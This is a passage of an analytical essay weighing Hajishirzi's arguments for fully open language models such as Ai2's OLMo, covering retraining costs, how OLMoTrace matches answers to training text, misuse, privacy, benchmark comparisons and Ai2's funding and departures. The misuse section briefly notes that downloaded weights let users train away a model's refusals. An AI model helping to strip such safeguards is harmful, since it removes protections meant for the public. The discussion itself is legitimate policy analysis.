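The cost objection applies to the premise that each released file lets researchers answer a different set of questions, and in particular to the code. In principle, anyone can use the code to train OLMo again without, say, Reddit, but most university groups could not repeat the whole of pre-training. Groeneveld and colleagues used 216 Nvidia A100 chips for one run of the 7B model and up to 1,024 AMD processors for another.

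None of the four studies on Ai2's list did so. Ahsan and colleagues used two A100s. Spiesberger and colleagues reran only the last part of training, in runs of two or three hours on eight A100s. To compare the two versions of Pythia, Cheng and colleagues used models that its developers had already trained. Studying existing models may be the most useful answer to the objection, because one well-funded group can train a pair of models that differ in one respect and hundreds of others can study them. Rerunning only the later stages, as in Hajishirzi's model flow, is also cheaper, but it doesn't help with questions about text used early in training.

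Using the data also takes a lot of computing power. Spiesberger and colleagues searched only 1% of the pre-training text because they lacked the resources to search more, and that took two days on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Marone said it is "still very hard to analyze huge piles of data". Even a partial search can prove that contamination exists, though, while a partial training run may not answer a research question at all.

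The case for training logs has the least support here, since none of these studies depended on them. The most likely users of the logs are other developers, a small group, who can look up what happened when OLMo's error jumped during training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* is largely about making training more stable, and readers can check its account against the logs.

### From small models to large ones

Even if all four premises are true of OLMo, we might still learn little from them about the largest commercial models. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, and most of the studies used versions with seven billion.

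Some findings seem to hold across model sizes. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the same effective cutoff in versions of Llama with 7, 13 and 65 billion weights, as one would expect of models trained on the same text. Other findings change with size. When Mo and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice test, larger ones, including Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemini, were more inclined than the 7B models to treat an invented drug as real because of how its name ended. Experiments on Olmo had detected a real tendency but would have led researchers to underestimate it in larger models. Mo and colleagues looked inside only two models, both with about seven billion weights, and cautioned that larger ones might work differently.

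The uncertainty about contamination concerns the data more than the size of the model. Companies train on far more text than Ai2 does, and Spiesberger and colleagues expect that text to contain more duplicates, partly because developers now produce additional training text by rewriting existing text on a large scale. The researchers can't measure this, and they did not study the most advanced training data for reinforcement learning. They showed that paraphrases can inflate a score, but not how much they inflate any commercial model's score.

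An open model closer in size to the commercial ones would help reduce the first of these uncertainties. Groeneveld and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a version of OLMo with 65 billion weights was still in training, but neither of the next two generations included a model that large.

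## Trust, misuse, competition and cost

Hajishirzi has also said that openness can help the public trust AI and that fully open models can compete with commercial ones. In her Columbia abstract, she also argues that researchers need a model's undisclosed details to study its risks.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

In 2024 Hajishirzi told Nicoud that the public has "no real understanding of why these models behave the way they do". She wanted demonstrations connecting a model's decisions to particular pieces of its training data. She admitted this was hard to do in a way the public could follow, and that "we're not there yet".

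Ai2 released a demonstration of this kind in April 2025. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which Hajishirzi co-wrote, describes a program that highlights phrases in an OLMo answer that also appear word for word in the training text, and shows the documents containing them. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the program searches 3.2 billion documents from every stage of training.

Reading through 4.6 trillion tokens for each answer would take far too long, so the program uses an index called a suffix array. This lists every position in the training text, sorted in dictionary order by the words that start there. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary. If the phrase isn't there, the closest match is next to the place where it would have been, so one search is enough. The program works in five steps:

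1. Starting from each token of the answer in turn, it finds the longest run of words that also appears in the training text. It drops any match that lies inside a longer one, continues past the end of a sentence or cuts a word in half.
2. It scores each match by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and keeps the matches with the lowest scores, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
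3. For each of these, it retrieves up to ten passages that contain the match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer, counting rare words for more, and colours them by relevance.

The second step favours unusual phrases over long ones. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the training text score one in a million, while two that each make up 0.001% score one in ten billion, so the program ranks the shorter match higher. Ranking by length alone had produced less relevant documents. The first three steps take about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

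A match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. In one of the paper's examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the program found pages with the same words. If Ai2 deleted one of those pages and trained the model again, the new model would almost certainly still get this right, because so many other pages contain the same fact. A page that states the fact in different words may have influenced the model just as much, but the program can't find it. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. Other methods estimate how much each training example influenced an answer, but they need too much computing power to use on trillions of tokens.

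Word-for-word matching has other limits. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran OLMoTrace on moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B. Of the matched text, 86% was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The decision's share is presumably low because the decision is short, but it is also the part people would most want explained. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) changed the names in pieces of code and tried to find the originals. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on pieces of seven tokens. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because each changed name breaks up the match.

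OLMoTrace therefore lets people see where a model may have learned a phrase, but it falls short of the explanation Hajishirzi wanted. In July 2026, after she had left, Ai2 described a less direct way to build trust, in which independent researchers examine the evidence so that nobody has to rely on the developer's word. The contamination studies are examples of this. But neither Hajishirzi's interview nor Ai2's statement gives evidence that ordinary users trust an open model more.

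### Misuse and safety research

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. A company that runs a closed model can block a user or correct a fault for everyone at once. A user who has downloaded a model's weights can train away its refusals or add new abilities. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, people can adapt open-weight models for almost any application.

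Some developers try to limit misuse through their licences. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a set of lecture slides for a Harvard course on AI safety, lists acceptable-use rules for Meta's Llama and a security review that the Chinese company Zhipu requires of very large businesses before they use GLM-5.3. Lambert adds that many such terms have never been tested in court. They are also unlikely to stop a criminal. Olmo's licence has no comparable restrictions.

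Hajishirzi does not discuss misuse in her interview with Nicoud, her 2025 statement on OpenAI's models or her Harvard abstract. The closest she came was telling Nicoud that her team was working on safety features for a phone app that ran OLMoE, a small OLMo model. Her argument about studying risks doesn't answer the objection about misuse, because a model that is easy to study can also be easy to misuse.

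Publishing the data and code adds to the danger in one way, by making it easier to build a similar model from scratch. Hajishirzi and her co-authors report that making Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. A well-funded group could follow the same recipe and add whatever data it liked. But it could adapt a much stronger open-weight model for less money, so the extra risk from Olmo's data and code is probably small for now.

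That is reassuring only while fully open models lag behind the best models. If they caught up, as Hajishirzi wants, the published recipe would be far more useful to someone planning harm, and her case for safety would be harder to defend.

Supporters of openness question whether secrecy is the right protection. On a 2025 Lawfare podcast, one speaker said that people who urge caution about releasing weights assume that restricting models is the main, and perhaps the only effective, safeguard against the worst risks. The speaker said this assumption deserves scrutiny. Lambert argues in his slides that AI needs more openness for safety, because open models support scientific progress and education.

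Open training data also makes some safety research possible. Researchers can remove a dangerous kind of text, retrain a small model and see whether the related ability disappears. In November 2026 Ai2 said that outsiders had used its releases to uncover unintended behaviours and the reuse of human-written text. Some safety testing needs less access. According to Ai2, the Digital Safety Research Institute held a live event to find faults in OLMo at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2024, but people can also look for harmful answers in a closed model.

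These are good reasons to have some fully open models for safety research, but they don't show that the most capable models should be open. Researchers could learn from a smaller model, and companies could apply the lessons to models they keep closed. Meta has wavered on openness. In August 2025 GeekWire reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had signalled that future models might not be open, citing possible safety concerns. By October 2026 Lambert was listing a new Meta model, Muse Spark Open, among those with downloadable weights.

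### Other people's words in the training data

Publishing training data can also harm people who never use the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make it easier to find copyrighted text, personal information and abusive language already in the training data.

Olmo 3 doesn't avoid the copyright problem. Willison told readers who wanted a model trained only on licensed data that Olmo 3 isn't one, because much of its text still comes from a web crawl. An author can search Olmo's data for her book and complain if she finds it, which she can't do with a closed model's data. But by releasing data that contains the book, Ai2 has also distributed another copy of it.

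Privacy problems are harder to fix. If someone finds their home address in the data and asks Ai2 to remove it, Ai2 can delete it from future versions, but not from copies that others have already downloaded. A closed model might still reveal the address in an answer, but strangers could not download all its training data and search it. FlexOlmo lets owners of private records contribute without publishing them, but it doesn't help people whose details are already on the web.

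Some communities may not want their data to be public. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the company's chief technology officer describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Researchers who demand open data from a project like this are asking it to break its promise to those communities.

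### How well fully open models compete

GeekWire reported that when Hajishirzi announced the Tülu 3 models in November 2024, she said they rivalled, and in some cases exceeded, proprietary models from OpenAI, Google and others in mathematics, following instructions and chat. Those models started from Meta's weights, so they weren't evidence about fully open models. OLMo 2 32B, released in March 2025, was a better example. Ai2 (2025) called it the first fully open model to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two of OpenAI's cheaper models.

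At Harvard, Hajishirzi claimed that Olmo 3 Think had narrowed the gap to models such as Qwen 3 32B. The Olmo 3 paper first reports results for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a version that performed better after more reinforcement learning. The table shows Olmo 3.1 Think 32B's scores on eight of the 16 tests.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
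| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| HumanEvalPlus (short programs) | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (harder programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 75.6 |

"Narrowing the gap" is a fair description of Olmo's results. Olmo did better on seven of the 16 tests and Qwen on nine. Olmo's average is slightly higher, at 75.9 against 75.1, but only because it led by almost 31 points on IFBench. Without that test, Qwen is ahead by 77.6 to 76.5. Another Alibaba model, Qwen 3 VL 32B, beat Olmo on 11 of the 16.

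The two models have about the same number of weights, so training Olmo on about a sixth as many tokens should have taken about a sixth as much computing power. This comparison leaves out the tokens used to train the closed models that wrote part of Olmo's training text.

All these rivals were of modest size and are now old. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index of overall ability, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka noted that companies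 may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Fully open models are further behind. In October 2026 the Marin project released Snowball, which has 67 billion weights but uses only about two billion of them for each token. Feuer (2026) estimated in *Post-Training in the Open* that Snowball was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Its average rank across a set of tests was slightly better than that of OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the difference was not statistically significant.

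The two delays can't simply be added, because Feuer compared models of similar size and Raschka compared the strongest of any size. Still, a fully open model that is nine months behind small open-weight models is probably at least a year behind the best closed ones. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the information about training data that the OSI's definition requires. Hajishirzi's claim held up well in late 2025 against open-weight models with about 32 billion weights, but it doesn't hold against the best models of late 2026.

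Fully open projects face difficulties besides money. Feuer writes that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other young AI companies have bought closed datasets from brokers instead. A fully open project can do this only if the seller agrees to let it publish the data. Marin also had to build its own post-training tools, and made more than 100 trial versions of Snowball in the process.

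### Who pays for open models

The National Science Foundation and Nvidia are supporting Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a five-year, $152 million project that is the largest known commitment to Ai2's open models. Noah Smith leads it, and Hajishirzi was one of the other principal investigators. Its new computing cluster came online in spring 2026.

Ai2's funding was changing at the same time. Its main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Paul Allen's instructions. In March 2026 GeekWire reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that the fund would stop giving Ai2 an overall annual sum and ask for proposals instead. These people expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building open models, although Ai2's 2026 programmes were fully funded. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's "work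 and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its wider strategy.

The same report said that Hajishirzi was expected to join Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which develops the company's most advanced models, while keeping her post at the University of Washington. Ali Farhadi, who had just left as Ai2's chief executive, was going too, along with Ranjay Krishna and Sophie Lebrecht. A week earlier, Hajishirzi had represented Ai2 on a panel with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the future of open models.

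GeekWire suggested the change in funding partly explained why researchers who build models were leaving. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, had said Farhadi wanted to do research at the extreme frontier of AI. Farhadi wrote that he wanted to explore what was possible "from within a frontier ecosystem". The report gives no reason from Hajishirzi.

By May at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including, according to GeekWire, the core of the OLMo effort. Six of the names were new: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. All six are among the 30 core contributors to the Olmo 3 paper. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures" and said it was still developing a fully open AI ecosystem. In August, Foley (2026) described Farhadi in *Microsoft 2.5* as the leader of the Superintelligence team, with a long-term aim of making Microsoft self-sufficient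 in AI. Hajishirzi does not appear to have publicly argued for openness since the move.

Ai2 has continued to release open models. In October 2026 it presented its work on Olmo Hybrid and Bolmo, two more open language models, and Asta, a set of AI tools for scientists. On 30 November Ai2 began a week of four releases with Olmicro, a suite of five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. Wiggers (2026) writes in *Introducing Olmicro* that the suite is meant for people with modest computing resources. All five models share a design and a training recipe, so researchers can compare how abilities develop at different sizes. Ai2 published the code, logs, evaluation results, checkpoints from throughout training, and shorter experiments with different designs.

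Olmicro fits Hajishirzi's scientific argument well but gives almost no support to her competitive one. Its largest model has about a twelfth as many weights as Olmo 3 32B, which makes it cheaper to retrain with one thing changed. The scientific case for full openness doesn't depend on anyone paying for it at the largest scale, because researchers could learn a great deal from small open models even if nobody ever published the data behind a leading one.

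Companies have less reason to pay for full openness than for open weights. Lambert suggests that some large companies back open models to make products that complement their own cheaper. Releasing the weights is enough for that, while publishing the data would expose the company to copyright claims and help rivals copy the model. Public money is an alternative. Mozilla points to the Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. In July 2026 Ai2 argued that American universities and nonprofits also need a workable way to build advanced systems.

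The funding available so far is small by industry standards. OMAI's $152 million comes to about $30 million a year, enough for around 11 training runs like Olmo 3's if the project paid for nothing else. Companies are spending billions on their most advanced models, and Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit".
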